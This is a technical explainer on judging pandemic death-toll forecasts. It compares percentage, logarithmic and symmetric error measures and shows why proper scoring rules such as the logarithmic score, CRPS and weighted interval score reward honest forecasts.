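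Anyone who picks forecasters by their average percentage error will therefore tend to pick the ones who guess low. Tofallis (2015), in *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection*, calls this a systematic bias that few practitioners know about. *Percentage and Relative Error Measures in Forecast Evaluation*, published in *Operations Research*, tested this on real data by combining analysts' stock price forecasts in several ways. Methods that always gave an answer below the mean or median generally scored better when error was measured as a percentage of the outcome, and methods that gave higher answers did better when it was measured as a percentage of the forecast.

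In an earlier paper, Tofallis suggested that dividing the error by the forecast instead may make sense in a controlled experiment, where scientists know the form of the underlying law and any departure from it may be a measurement error. Where nobody knows the true model, he recommended dividing by the observed value. Nobody knows the true model of a pandemic, so following his advice means using the measure whose bias he later described.

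Symmetric percentage error gives the same score to a forecast ten times too low and one ten times too high. But it cannot exceed 200%, so a tenfold miss already scores 164% and a hundredfold miss only 196%. It can also score equal absolute misses differently. If the toll is a million, forecasts of 500,000 and 1,500,000 are both off by half a million, yet they score 67% and 40%. Goodwin and Lawton objected to this in *On the asymmetry of the symmetric mean absolute percentage error* (1999). Researchers also disagree about the definition. R-bloggers' *Errors on percentage errors* describes one version that is exactly half of another, under which a tenfold miss in either direction would score 82%, and points out that several researchers have published the wrong range for their own formula.

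The choice of error measure hardly matters for small misses. Bosse and colleagues show that when forecast and outcome are close, the difference between their natural logarithms is approximately the percentage error, whichever number is the divisor. A forecast 10% too high has a natural log error of 0.095, and the three percentage measures give 10%, 9% and 9.5%. The log error is closest to the symmetric percentage error, and the two match fairly well up to a factor of two or three. This may be why *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures*, a large empirical comparison of forecasting methods, found only small discrepancies between measures. That finding is little reassurance when judging pandemic forecasts, because at a factor of ten the percentages for a single forecast range from 90% to 900%.

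### Why forecasters need to know the measure

The choice of measure also affects which number a forecaster should give. Gneiting showed this by simulating 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset whose value averaged about 1. A "statistician" knew the process that generated the values and always forecast the true mean for the day. An "optimist" forecast 5 every day, and a "pessimist" forecast 0.05. Gneiting scored all three in four standard ways. Lower scores are better, and a percentage error of 100% is written as 1.00.

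| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Error ÷ outcome | Error ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |
| "Mr. Bayes" | 5.07 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The pessimist, who knew nothing, beat the statistician on absolute error and on error as a percentage of the outcome. The optimist beat her on error as a percentage of the forecast. The statistician lost because she reported the mean, which is the best forecast only under squared error. "Mr. Bayes" is the same statistician after learning which measure Gneiting would use. He gave a different number for each measure and was never beaten. For error as a percentage of the outcome, he forecast 0.0000000001 every day, which kept his error at about 100%, the most a forecast can miss by when it is too low.

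Gneiting calls a measure *consistent* for a summary of a forecaster's beliefs, such as the mean or the median, if reporting that summary always gives the forecaster the lowest expected error. The measure is strictly consistent if every other number gives a higher expected error. (Proper scoring rules apply the same idea to a whole predictive distribution.) Squared error is consistent for the mean. Every measure consistent for the median has, under mild technical conditions, the form

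½ | g(x) − g(y) |

where g is a function that never decreases. If g leaves the number unchanged, the formula is half the absolute error. If g is the logarithm, it is half the log error. These two measures therefore call for the same forecast, the median, although they can rank forecasters differently once the outcome is known.

The mean also has a consistent measure that depends only on the ratio of outcome to forecast, y/x − ln(y/x) − 1. In the running example, the low forecaster scores 6.7 and the high forecaster 1.4, so this measure penalizes the underestimate more, whereas percentage of the outcome penalizes the overestimate more. Some summaries have no consistent measure. Gneiting proves this for the average of the worst outcomes, which banks use to describe risk. A health ministry that asked only for the average toll in the worst 5% of cases would have no consistent way to score the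 answers.

### One belief and its best numbers

Suppose a forecaster's median estimate for a new pandemic is 1,000,000 deaths, with a 90% chance that the toll falls between 100,000 and 10,000,000. Suppose also that the logarithm of the toll follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. The toll then has a *lognormal* distribution, with a long tail of very large values.

Let m be the median toll and σ the standard deviation of the toll's natural logarithm. A normal distribution has 5% of its probability more than 1.645 standard deviations above its mean, and here that point corresponds to a toll ten times the median. So 1.645σ = ln 10 = 2.303, which gives σ = 1.40 and σ² = 1.96.

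**Absolute error** is lowest on average when the forecast is the median of the forecaster's probability distribution, here 1,000,000. Raising the forecast by one death reduces the error by one if the toll turns out higher and adds one if it turns out lower, so raising it lowers the expected error as long as more than half the probability lies above the forecast.

**Log error.** The same argument works with small steps on the log scale, because taking logarithms doesn't change which tolls are above the forecast. The best number is again 1,000,000. It is also best under symmetric percentage error, because this belief is balanced around its median on the log scale.

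**Squared error.** The expected squared error equals the variance of the toll plus (x − mean)², so the best number is the mean. To find it, write the toll as m × e^z, where z is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The density of z is proportional to e^(−z²/2σ²), and the mean requires multiplying that density by e^z and adding up. Completing the square in the exponent gives

z − z²/2σ² = −(z − σ²)²/2σ² + σ²/2

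The first term on the right is a bell curve of the same width, with its centre moved up by σ². Its total probability is still 1, so only the constant remains, and the mean is m × e^(σ²/2), or 2.66 million. *Commentary on evaluating hierarchical forecasts* points out that the best numbers under absolute and squared error coincide only when the belief is symmetric. This belief has a long upper tail, so the two differ here.

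When the miss is measured as a **percentage of the outcome**, raising the forecast by one death changes the error by 1/y, so a low toll carries more weight than a high one. The best number is the median of a new curve, made by dividing the probability of each toll by the toll. Dividing by the toll means multiplying by e^(−z), and completing the square again shows that this moves the centre of the bell curve down by σ². The best number is therefore m × e^(−σ²), or about 141,000.

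**The error as a percentage of the forecast** is |1 − y/x|, where x is the forecast and y is the actual toll. Raising x changes this error in proportion to y, so high tolls carry more weight. That weighting moves the centre of the curve up by σ² on the log scale, so the best forecast is m × e^(σ²), or about 7.1 million deaths.

The forecaster therefore has four different best numbers, and the highest is 50 times the lowest. The next table shows the average error the forecaster should expect, given their own beliefs, from reporting each one.

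| Number reported | Chance the toll is higher | Absolute error | % of the outcome | % of the forecast | Log error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 141,000 | 92% | 2.53 million | 84% | 1,797% | 0.90 |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 2.23 million | 223% | 223% | 0.49 |
| 2.66 million | 24% | 2.75 million | 633% | 103% | 0.60 |
| 7.1 million | 8% | 5.95 million | 1,797% | 84% | 0.90 |

A forecaster who wants a low expected error as a percentage of the outcome should report 141,000 deaths, even while believing that the toll will almost certainly be higher. Even a forecast of zero deaths does better on that measure than the median, because its error is always 100% and the median's expected error is 223%. Absolute error gives only weak protection against low forecasts here, since reporting 141,000 instead of the median raises the expected absolute error by just 13%.

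Suppose both forecasters in the running example were as uncertain as this one, and each gave the number they expected to score best. If the low forecaster expected error to be measured as a percentage of the outcome, a forecast of 100,000 implies a median of about 710,000. If the high forecaster expected error to be measured as a percentage of the forecast, a forecast of 10,000,000 implies a median of about 1.4 million. The forecasts are 100 times apart, but the medians differ by a factor of 2, and both are within a factor of 1.5 of the truth.

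### Say which number is wanted

Gneiting says organisers can prevent this by announcing the measure before anyone forecasts, or by asking for a particular summary, such as the median, and then using a measure consistent with it. He does not consider the usual practice of asking for "some" forecast and then applying "some" measure meaningful. He quotes the economists Engelberg, Manski and Williams, who note that people asked for their "best prediction" are not told what "best" means. Some may report a mean, others a median or the most likely value.

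The April 2020 survey of British experts and laypeople asked for a best guess, which a respondent could reasonably take to mean the single most likely toll. For the lognormal belief, that toll is about 141,000, because a lognormal curve peaks at m × e^(−σ²). A careful respondent could therefore answer 0.85 log units below their own median without making a mistake.

A clearer request would be "Give the number of deaths that you think the actual toll is as likely to be above as below." That asks for the median without requiring the forecaster to know any statistics. The organiser can then score the answer with absolute error, log error or both.

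Judges of old forecasts can't reword the question, but the forecaster's wording sometimes shows what the number means. Epstein wrote that a world toll under 50,000 was more probable than not, which puts his median below 50,000. Log error is a fair measure of that statement, and it is at least 2.1 against the 7.0 million deaths reported by the end of 2023. If the wording doesn't show what the number means, the judge should read it as a median, say so, and remember that a very unsure forecaster may have meant something else.

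### The case for the log ratio

Morley and colleagues want a measure that makes sense across orders of magnitude, penalises over- and underprediction by the same factor equally, is easy to interpret, and holds up when the data contain outliers. Average percentage error treats over- and underprediction unequally and is sensitive to outliers. They start instead from the ratio of forecast to outcome, which Tofallis named the *accuracy ratio*, and take its logarithm. The absolute value of this logarithm is the log error, and its sign gives the direction of the miss, so the low forecaster gets −1 and the high one +1.

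Tofallis simulated data in which errors grow with the size of the quantity, as they do in epidemics, and found that the log ratio was far better than average percentage error at picking the right model. He also proved that a regression fitted by minimising the squared log ratio predicts the geometric mean, the number whose logarithm is the average of the logarithms. For a lognormal belief, the geometric mean is the median. Nobody has an equally simple description of what a model fitted by minimising percentage error predicts.

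The log ratio also works well when counts are revised. In the earlier switch from reported to excess deaths, both forecasters' signed log ratios fall by 0.44. As percentages of the outcome, the high forecaster's miss falls from 900% to 265%, while the low forecaster's rises from 90% to 96%.

To summarise many forecasts, Morley and colleagues take the median of the log errors and turn it back into a percentage, which they call the median symmetric accuracy. With natural logarithms, it is

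100 × (e^(median of | ln(x/y) |) − 1)

A median symmetric accuracy of 100% means that half the forecasts were within a factor of 2. In the running example, both forecasters would get 900%. An outlier can affect a median much less than an average. When the team scored daily predictions of electrons near geostationary satellites, one prediction that was wildly too high raised the average percentage error from 276% to about 263,000%, but raised the median symmetric accuracy only from 178% to 180%.

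Some researchers take logarithms first and then compute a percentage error on the results, which gives a meaningless figure. In the running example, this compares 5 and 7 with 6, so both tenfold misses become 17%. A tenfold miss on an outcome of 1,000 deaths would be 33%, so the same miss looks smaller in a larger epidemic. Morley and colleagues calculated this percentage for the satellite forecasts and got 6.7%, although half of those forecasts were off by a factor of 2.8 or more.

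### Zeros, small counts and lives

Zero has no logarithm, and the log error grows without limit as a forecast approaches zero. Percentages don't solve the problem. A forecast of zero has an error of 100% of the outcome, and a symmetric error of 200%, whether one person dies or ten million do. Its error as a percentage of the forecast is undefined, because it would require dividing by zero. The percentage of the outcome is undefined for the same reason when the outcome is zero. These cases arise because a forecaster may sensibly expect no deaths in a small country or from an outbreak that looks contained.

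A common remedy is to add a small number a to both forecast and outcome before taking logarithms. Bosse and colleagues, who used a = 1, suggest as a rule of thumb that this makes little difference to values above 5a and a negligible difference to values above 50a. But when the forecast is zero, the choice of a largely determines the score. Against an outcome of a million deaths, the log error is 6 if a is 1, 5 if a is 10, and 3 if a is 1,000. The low forecaster's log error rounds to 1.00 in all three cases. A judge who expects forecasts of zero should therefore fix a before seeing any forecasts.

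Morley and colleagues prefer a floor. They replace any value below what an instrument can reliably detect with that threshold, because a reading of zero doesn't mean that nothing was there. A judge of death forecasts could likewise treat every number below 100 as 100. But they warn that this makes forecasts look too accurate when zeros are common. Suppose 20 new viruses appear, 19 kill fewer than 100 people each, and one kills a million. Someone who always forecasts zero has a log error of 0 nineteen times and 4 once, an average of 0.2. Someone who always forecasts 1,000 averages 1.1. The first forecaster scores much better despite giving no warning of the only pandemic. For rare events, Morley and colleagues suggest scoring categories or probabilities, which here would mean asking for the chance that deaths will pass some threshold.

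Very small counts cause trouble even without zeros, because chance alone produces large ratios. If a town can expect four deaths and each happens independently, the count will be 0 or 1 about 9% of the time, and even a forecaster who knew the true average would then be wrong by a factor of four or more. With a million expected deaths, chance would typically shift the total by about 0.1%. Deaths in epidemics cluster, so the real variation is larger in both cases. Bosse and colleagues call log scores unreliable when the observed numbers are very small, and note that places with few cases may get too much weight in an average.

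The log error also doesn't show how many deaths a forecast missed by. Suppose one outbreak kills 1,000 people and another kills 1,000,000. Forecaster A predicts 1,000 and 100,000, and forecaster B predicts 100 and 1,000,000. Both have an average log error of 0.5, but A's forecasts were wrong by 900,000 deaths in total and B's by 900.

Bosse and colleagues cite an argument that scores should give more weight to places with many cases, because those matter most for public health. They answer that officials may care especially about the moment when low numbers start to rise, which absolute error gives little weight. They suggest combining scores from both scales, weighted by what the forecast's users care about. Even combined, the scores leave out any difference in harm between preparing too much and preparing too little. For a single forecast, the judge can avoid weights and state the ratio,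 its direction and the number of deaths.

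## Score a forecast given as a probability distribution

Suppose two forecasters both give a median of 100,000 deaths for a pandemic that goes on to kill 1,000,000. Both have a log error of 1, but the first was more confident. Each forecast is a bell curve on the base-10 log scale, with a standard deviation of 0.3 for the first forecaster and 1.0 for the second.

| | Narrow forecast | Wide forecast |
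|---|---|---|
| Median | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Standard deviation (log₁₀) | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| 90% interval | 32,000 to 312,000 | 2,300 to 4.4 million |
| Chance of 1,000,000 deaths or more | 1 in 2,300 | 1 in 6 |

A toll of a million would be moderately surprising to the forecaster with the wide distribution, but the forecaster with the narrow one had almost ruled it out. A scoring rule measures that difference.

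### Why a proper rule rewards honesty

A scoring rule takes a predictive distribution and an outcome and returns a score. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, treat scores as rewards, so higher is better. Epidemiologists mostly reverse the sign, as do the formulas below, so lower is better.

Let Q be the distribution a forecaster believes and P the one they report. Write S(P, Q) for the score they should expect from reporting P if outcomes really follow Q. The rule is proper if

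S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for every P and Q

and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when P = Q. Under a proper rule, nobody can improve their expected score by reporting something they don't believe. Under a strictly proper one, any departure from the belief makes the expected score worse.

Many sensible-looking rules fail this test. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 10% chance of fewer than 100,000 deaths, an 80% chance of 100,000 to 10 million, and a 10% chance of more. One such rule, the linear score, is minus the probability given to the range that occurred. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. The table shows the forecaster's expected scores for four possible reports.

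| Reported chances (low, middle, high) | Expected linear score | Expected logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, 60%, 20% | −0.52 | 0.73 |
| 10%, 80%, 10% (honest) | −0.66 | 0.64 |
| 5%, 90%, 5% | −0.73 | 0.68 |
| 0%, 100%, 0% | −0.80 | infinite |

A forecaster gets the best expected linear score by claiming to be certain, so the linear score is improper. The logarithmic score is proper because forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe.

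We can prove that this always happens. Let q be the believed probability of each range and p the reported one. Reporting p instead of q raises the expected logarithmic score by the sum of q × ln(q/p) over all the ranges. For any positive number t, ln t is at most t − 1, with equality only at t = 1. Setting t = p/q and multiplying by q shows that q × ln(p/q) is at most p − q for each range. The sum of p − q over all the ranges is 0 because both sets of probabilities add to 1, so the sum of q × ln(p/q) is at most 0. The increase in the score is the negative of that sum, so it is never negative, and it is zero only if every p equals its q.

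*Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) traces the systematic use of these rules to the 1970s, in meteorology, economics and psychology. Infinitely many rules are strictly proper, and all of them give the best expected score to a forecaster who reports the true distribution. But most real comparisons are between imperfect forecasts, and Du (2020) stresses in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* that strictly proper rules can rank two such forecasts differently.

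The guarantee also holds only on average, so an overconfident forecaster can get lucky on any one occasion. The narrow forecast would have beaten the wide one on both of the main scores described below if the toll had fallen within a factor of about 3 of 100,000.

### The logarithmic score

For a forecast given as a curve, the logarithmic score is

LogS = −ln p(y)

where p(y) is the height of the curve, the probability density, at the outcome y. For a bell curve with standard deviation σ, centred z standard deviations from the outcome, this becomes

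LogS = ln(σ√(2π)) + z²/2

The first term grows with the forecast's spread, and the second grows with the size of the miss in standard deviations. On the base-10 log scale, the outcome is 3.33 standard deviations from the narrow forecast's median and 1 standard deviation from the wide forecast's.

- Narrow: −0.285 + 5.556 = 5.27
- Wide: 0.919 + 0.5 = 1.42

The difference is 3.85, and e^3.85 is about 47, so the wide forecast gave 47 times as much density to what happened. Du recommends interpreting logarithmic scores as differences between forecasts. A single score means little because it depends on the units, and it can even be negative. Du also interprets the difference in terms of gambling. If two people bet all their money at the same odds, each dividing it among the possible outcomes in proportion to their forecast probabilities, the one who used the wide forecast ends up with 47 times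 as much as the other.

### The continuous ranked probability score

The logarithmic score uses only the density at the outcome. The CRPS uses the whole distribution. Let F(x) be the forecast probability that the toll is x or lower. Then

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx

where 1{x ≥ y} equals 1 if x is at least the outcome y and 0 otherwise. A perfect forecast would jump from 0 to 1 exactly at y, and the CRPS measures how far the forecast is from that jump at every possible toll.

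The same formula shows why the rule is proper. Suppose the forecaster believes that a toll of x or lower has probability Q(x). The expected value of the squared term at x is (F(x) − Q(x))² + Q(x)(1 − Q(x)). The second part doesn't depend on the report, and the first is zero only if F(x) = Q(x). Reporting F instead of Q therefore worsens the expected score by the area under (F − Q)². Gneiting and Raftery prove strict propriety for distributions with a finite mean, which some heavy-tailed forecasts lack.

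An equivalent form is easier to interpret:

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

Here X and X′ are two independent random draws from the forecast, and E means the average. The first term is the average distance between a draw and the outcome. The second is half the average distance between two draws, which measures the forecast's spread. If the rule left out the second term, forecasters would do best by putting all their probability on the median.

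| On the base-10 log scale | Narrow forecast | Wide forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance to the outcome | 1.00 | 1.17 |
| Half the average distance between draws | 0.17 | 0.56 |
| CRPS | 0.83 | 0.60 |

Measured in orders of magnitude, the wide forecast is on average further from the outcome, but it gets the better score because it allows for much more uncertainty.

For a forecast that puts all its probability on one number, the second term is zero and the CRPS is the absolute error, or the log error if the judge works on the log scale. On the log scale, a point forecast of 100,000 scores 1.00, worse than either distribution. A judge can therefore use the CRPS to compare a point forecast with a full distribution. The logarithmic score doesn't allow this comparison because a point forecast gives zero density to every other outcome.

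### Forecasts given as quantiles

Few epidemiologists publish a full curve. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts from many teams, asked for the median and the ends of 11 intervals, from a 10% interval to a 98% one. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, explain how to score such forecasts, starting from a single interval. Suppose a forecaster gives a central interval from l to u that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α. The interval score is

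IS = (u − l) + (2/α) × (l − y) if y is below l, or + (2/α) × (y − u) if y is above u

The score is a penalty equal to the interval's width plus, if the outcome falls outside the interval, the distance to the nearer end multiplied by 2/α. For an 80% interval, α is 0.2 and the multiplier is 10. The narrow forecaster's 80% interval runs from 4.62 to 5.38 on the log scale, so the score is 0.77 for width plus 10 × 0.615 for the miss, or 6.92. The wide forecaster's interval, from 3.72 to 6.28, contains the outcome and scores 2.56.

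The WIS combines K intervals with the median m:

WIS = 1/(K + ½) × ( ½|y − m| + sum of (α/2) × IS over all intervals )

The weight α/2 cancels the multiplier 2/α, so the score splits into three simple parts. Each is a total divided by K + ½:

- **Spread:** the sum of (α/2) × (u − l).
- **Overprediction:** the sum of the distances by which the outcome falls below each interval, plus half its distance below the median.
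- **Underprediction:** the same distances when the outcome is above the intervals and the median.

The scores below use the hub's 11 intervals and cover the two forecasts, plus a third with the narrow forecast's spread and a median of 10,000,000.

| Forecast (log scale) | Spread | Over | Under | WIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median 100,000, SD 0.3 | 0.064 | 0 | 0.712 | 0.776 |
| Median 100,000, SD 1.0 | 0.213 | 0 | 0.321 | 0.534 |
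| Median 10,000,000, SD 0.3 | 0.064 | 0.712 | 0 | 0.776 |

The narrow forecast did badly because its penalty for underprediction was 0.39 higher, while its penalty for spread was only 0.15 lower. Each WIS is slightly below the matching CRPS because the hub's intervals give extra weight to the extreme quantiles, which contribute little to the score in this example.

The WIS approaches the CRPS as the number of evenly spaced intervals grows. Software packages can calculate the WIS slightly differently. The scoringutils documentation page *Weighted interval score (WIS)* describes an option that counts the median twice, which would raise the narrow forecast's score from 0.776 to 0.785. A judge should use the same setting for every forecaster.

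### Which scores depend on the scale

All the scores so far treat a tenfold underestimate and a tenfold overestimate alike because they use the logarithm of deaths. Scoring the deaths themselves removes this symmetry. The table adds a fourth forecast, with a median of 5,000,000, and the outcome is still 1,000,000.

| Forecast | CRPS, log scale | CRPS, natural scale (deaths) | LogS, log scale | LogS, natural scale |
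|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median 100,000, SD 0.3 | 0.83 | 0.83 million | 5.27 | 19.92 |
| Median 100,000, SD 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.56 million | 1.42 | 16.07 |
| Median 5,000,000, SD 0.3 | 0.53 | 2.97 million | 2.43 | 17.08 |
| Median 10,000,000, SD 0.3 | 0.83 | 6.94 million | 5.27 | 19.92 |

Moving the narrow forecast's median from 100,000 to 10,000,000 leaves its log-scale CRPS unchanged but raises its natural-scale CRPS from about 0.83 million to 6.9 million. The first forecast scores 0.83 in both columns by coincidence. Changing the scale can also reverse rankings. The forecast of 5,000,000 has the best CRPS of the four on the log scale but ranks third on the natural scale, behind both forecasts of 100,000.

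The logarithmic score gives the four forecasts the same ranking on both scales, with the same gaps between them. Switching from deaths to log₁₀ deaths stretches the axis, so the height of a density has to change to keep the total probability at 1. At a toll of y, the density on the log scale is the density on the natural scale multiplied by y × ln 10. For a million deaths, this factor is 2.3 million for every forecast. Its natural logarithm, 14.65, is the difference between the two LogS columns in every row, so it cancels when a judge subtracts one forecast's score from another's. Du proves that score differences stay the same under any smooth one-to-one transformation.

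The CRPS has no such cancellation because it adds up distances along the axis, and the transformation changes long distances and short ones differently. Du shows this with two wind forecasts. When the judge scores wind speed, one forecast has the better CRPS for speeds up to 11.5. When the judge scores the cube of the speed, which determines the power a turbine can produce, the same forecast has the better CRPS up to about 11.9. Between those speeds, which forecast scores better depends on whether the judge scores speed or power, although neither forecaster's beliefs have changed.

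Bosse and colleagues give a small-count example in which two forecasts have a mean of 10, but one is much more spread out. On the natural scale, the spread-out forecast wins whenever the outcome is far from 10. On the log scale, it loses when the outcome is large, because it gave a lot of probability to counts near zero, which are very far from the outcome in relative terms. They describe the example as somewhat constructed. In the European COVID-19 forecasts they studied, the rankings for a single forecast mostly stayed the same when the scale changed, but the averages changed much more.

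The averages change because even a perfect forecaster's expected CRPS grows with the forecaster's uncertainty. For a bell curve with standard deviation σ, it is about σ/√π. If the standard deviation is always 30% of the expected toll, a perfect forecaster should expect a natural-scale CRPS of about 170 deaths for an outbreak that kills 1,000 and 170,000 for one that kills a million. On a natural-log scale, both come to about 0.17. Bosse and colleagues call this stabilising the variance. The log transformation does this only if uncertainty grows in proportion to the toll. If the counts vary only as much as independent random events would, the standard deviation grows with the square root of the toll, and the right transformation is the square root. Bosse and colleagues recommend reporting scores on both the transformed and natural scales.

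Another way to compare scores across targets of different sizes is to standardise the scoring rule. *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules* (2019) proposes a way to do this that keeps the rule proper. Bosse and colleagues object that the standardised CRPS doesn't correspond to a relative error and is harder to interpret.

### What the log scale says about growth

The link between log error and the error in the growth rate takes only a few lines to derive. Let y₀ be the count on the day of the forecast and r the average daily growth rate over the next t days. Then

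y = y₀ × e^(rt)

A forecaster who starts from the same count and expects an average growth rate of r̂ forecasts y₀ × e^(r̂t). Taking natural logarithms and subtracting gives

| ln(forecast) − ln(outcome) | = t × | r̂ − r |

The starting count cancels whatever path the epidemic took, because r is the average growth rate between the first count and the last. A forecaster can therefore get a good score from errors that offset each other, such as expecting a wave too early and too small.

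The same relation holds for whole distributions. If a forecaster is unsure only about r, their distribution for ln y is their distribution for r stretched by a factor of t, so the log-scale CRPS is t times the CRPS of the growth-rate forecast. Suppose the two forecasters looked 100 days ahead and both median growth rates were too low by 0.023 a day. The narrow forecaster stated an uncertainty in the growth rate of 0.007 a day, and the wide one 0.023. Their CRPS values, converted to natural logarithms and divided by 100, are 0.019 a day for the narrow forecaster and 0.014 for the wide one.

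Errors in growth compound, so a judge should compare forecasts made equally far ahead. A wrong starting count also affects the score. If a forecaster starts from reported deaths but the judge uses excess deaths, the gap between the two counts adds to the error even when the growth rate is perfect. If the judge also uses reported deaths, a constant undercount cancels out.

### Transform first, then score

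To calculate the CRPS on a log scale, a judge takes the logarithms of the forecast and the outcome before scoring. This is easy with quantiles, because the logarithm of a forecaster's 90% quantile is the 90% quantile of their distribution for the logarithm of deaths. Taking the logarithm of the CRPS itself gives an improper score.

Bosse and colleagues demonstrated this in a simulation. They drew outcomes from a lognormal distribution, with a standard deviation of 1 on the natural log scale, and scored forecasts that were correct except for the standard deviation, which they varied from 0.1 to 2. On average, the ordinary CRPS and the CRPS of the log-transformed forecasts were both lowest at the true value of 1. The average logarithm of the CRPS was lowest at 0.9, so a forecaster could improve their average score by overstating their certainty.

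Averaging the logarithms of CRPS values favors narrow forecasts because a logarithm gives large rewards for scores close to zero. Suppose one forecaster gets CRPS values of 1 and 9 on two forecasts, and another gets 4 and 5. The averages are 5 and 4.5, so the second forecaster did better, since a lower CRPS is better. But the averages of the base-10 logarithms are 0.48 and 0.65, so the first appears to have done better. Narrow forecasts produce more of these mixed results, with some near-perfect scores and some terrible ones. The distortion in the simulation was modest, but favoring narrow forecasts is the most dangerous kind of error when forecasting pandemics.

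Dividing the CRPS by the outcome is also improper, and it favours low forecasts for the same reason that measuring error as a percentage of the outcome does. The forecaster whose lognormal belief has a median of 1,000,000 would score best by reporting a distribution of the same width with a median of 141,000, so giving a full distribution doesn't remove the bias. Dividing by a count known on the day of the forecast is harmless, since it only changes the units.

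The CRPS stays proper on a transformed scale if the judge fixes the transformation in advance. This holds even if the transformation adds a small number a to each death count, because zero has no logarithm. But adding a can make cautious forecasts for small outbreaks look very wide. With a = 1, an interval from 0 to 1,000 deaths is 3 units wide on the log₁₀ scale, while one from 10 to 1,000 is about 2 units wide.

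### How severe should a score be?

The main dispute is over how to score a forecaster who gave almost no probability to what happened. The logarithmic score grows without limit as that probability approaches zero, while the CRPS grows only in proportion to the distance between the forecast and the outcome. Here are the log-scale scores of the narrow and wide forecasts for three possible tolls.

| Deaths | LogS, narrow | LogS, wide | CRPS, narrow | CRPS, wide |
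|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | −0.29 | 0.92 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.27 | 1.42 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| 10,000,000 | 21.94 | 2.92 | 1.83 | 1.45 |

If both forecasters issued the same kind of forecast many times, the narrow forecaster would need 16 exact hits to make up for a single hundredfold miss under the logarithmic score, but only three under the CRPS.

Bracher and colleagues think this makes the logarithmic score fragile, especially for a disease as hard to predict as COVID-19, where even good modellers will sometimes be far off. They also prefer a score that takes distance into account. In their example, two forecasts of hospital demand have means of 60 and 80 beds, and the true number is 190. The forecast of 60 gets a slightly better logarithmic score (9.37 against 9.69) because its longer tail gave the outcome a little more probability. The forecast of 80 gets a better WIS (87.8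 against 103.9). A hospital that prepared for the pessimistic case, the 95% quantile, would have had 118 beds under the first forecast and 128 under the second, so Bracher and colleagues argue that the second was more useful.

The argument for the logarithmic score starts from a claim by the statistician José Bernardo, quoted by Gneiting and Raftery, that only the probability given to a small interval around the true value should count. Under some regularity conditions, the logarithmic score is the only proper rule for continuous outcomes that satisfies this, apart from trivial rescalings. Du defends it by arguing that the CRPS can reward forecasters for outcomes they considered impossible. Suppose a forecaster thinks a new virus will kill either about 1,000 people or about 10 million, with equal probability and nothing in between. If it kills 100,000, the log-scale CRPS is 1.0, the same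 as for 1,000 or 10 million deaths. If each peak has some width, 100,000 even scores better than the centre of either peak. The logarithmic score for 100,000 deaths would be very bad or infinite. Early forecasts of a new virus often do have two peaks, one for containment and one for a pandemic, so the objection matters here.

The rules also treat overconfidence differently. Suppose the logarithm of the toll truly follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and forecasters get the centre right but state the wrong spread. Du works through this type of case, and with one spread half the true value and another double, the expected scores are:

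| Stated standard deviation | Expected LogS | Expected CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.23 | 0.61 |
| 1 (true) | 1.42 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 1.74 | 0.66 |

The honest forecaster gets the best score under both the logarithmic score and the CRPS, but the underconfident forecaster comes second under the logarithmic score and the overconfident one under the CRPS. In *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R*, Bosse, Gruson and colleagues (2022) suggest that someone forecasting hospital capacity might therefore want the logarithmic score, because too much caution is better than too much confidence. Bracher and colleagues used hospital beds to argue for the WIS, though they accept that the logarithmic score may suit situations where a single misguided forecast has severe consequences.

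The choice of score can greatly affect how a model is judged. Bracher and colleagues rescored 26 models from the 2016/17 season of FluSight, the CDC's influenza forecasting challenge. The same three models came out best on every score. Two others did comparatively well on the CRPS and WIS but exceptionally badly on the logarithmic score, because their central estimates were good and their tails were too thin.

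The argument about fragility applies mainly to averages, where one terrible score can hide a hundred decent ones. It matters less when judging a single forecast of a single pandemic. An enormous or infinite logarithmic score is then a correct sign that the forecaster had all but excluded what happened, and a judge can say so in words next to the log-scale CRPS. The stronger objections are practical. The score needs a density, which a set of quantiles doesn't provide, so the judge would have to guess the shape of the tail for any outcome outside the widest interval. With a 98% interval, this would happen to even a perfect forecaster once in 50 forecasts, or about once a week when forecasting for more than 50 US states and territories. If outcomes are whole numbers, forecasters can also exploit densities by placing tall, thin spikes on the possible values. Gneiting and Raftery report that this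 problem came up at a forecasting competition in 2005. Scoring the probability of each count or range, instead of a density, prevents it.

### Why softening the logarithmic score backfires

FluSight avoided infinite scores by capping them at 10, the score for a probability of about 1 in 22,000. Bracher and colleagues note that this makes the score improper. Once a range's probability is below that level, lowering it to zero doesn't worsen the score, and the forecaster can move the probability to a range where it could improve the score. Forecasters also have an incentive to report zero for some probabilities above that level. Suppose a forecaster believes that a range has a small probability q. Reporting q contributes about q × (1 − ln q) to the expected score, and reporting zero contributes 10q. Reporting zero therefore gives the better expected score whenever ln q is below −9, or q is below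 about 1 in 8,100.

The gain from one range is tiny, but a tail may contain many ranges. Suppose a forecaster gives 90% to one range of tolls and spreads the other 10% evenly over 1,000 finer ranges, so that each has a probability of 1 in 10,000. The honest report has an expected score of 1.016. Giving the main range 100% has an expected score of 0.1 × 10, or 1.000. Because of the cut-off, the forecaster scores better by leaving out a 10% chance of disaster. Forecasters who fear an infinite score can honestly avoid it by keeping a little probability on outcomes to which their model gives zero probability, since the model may be wrong.

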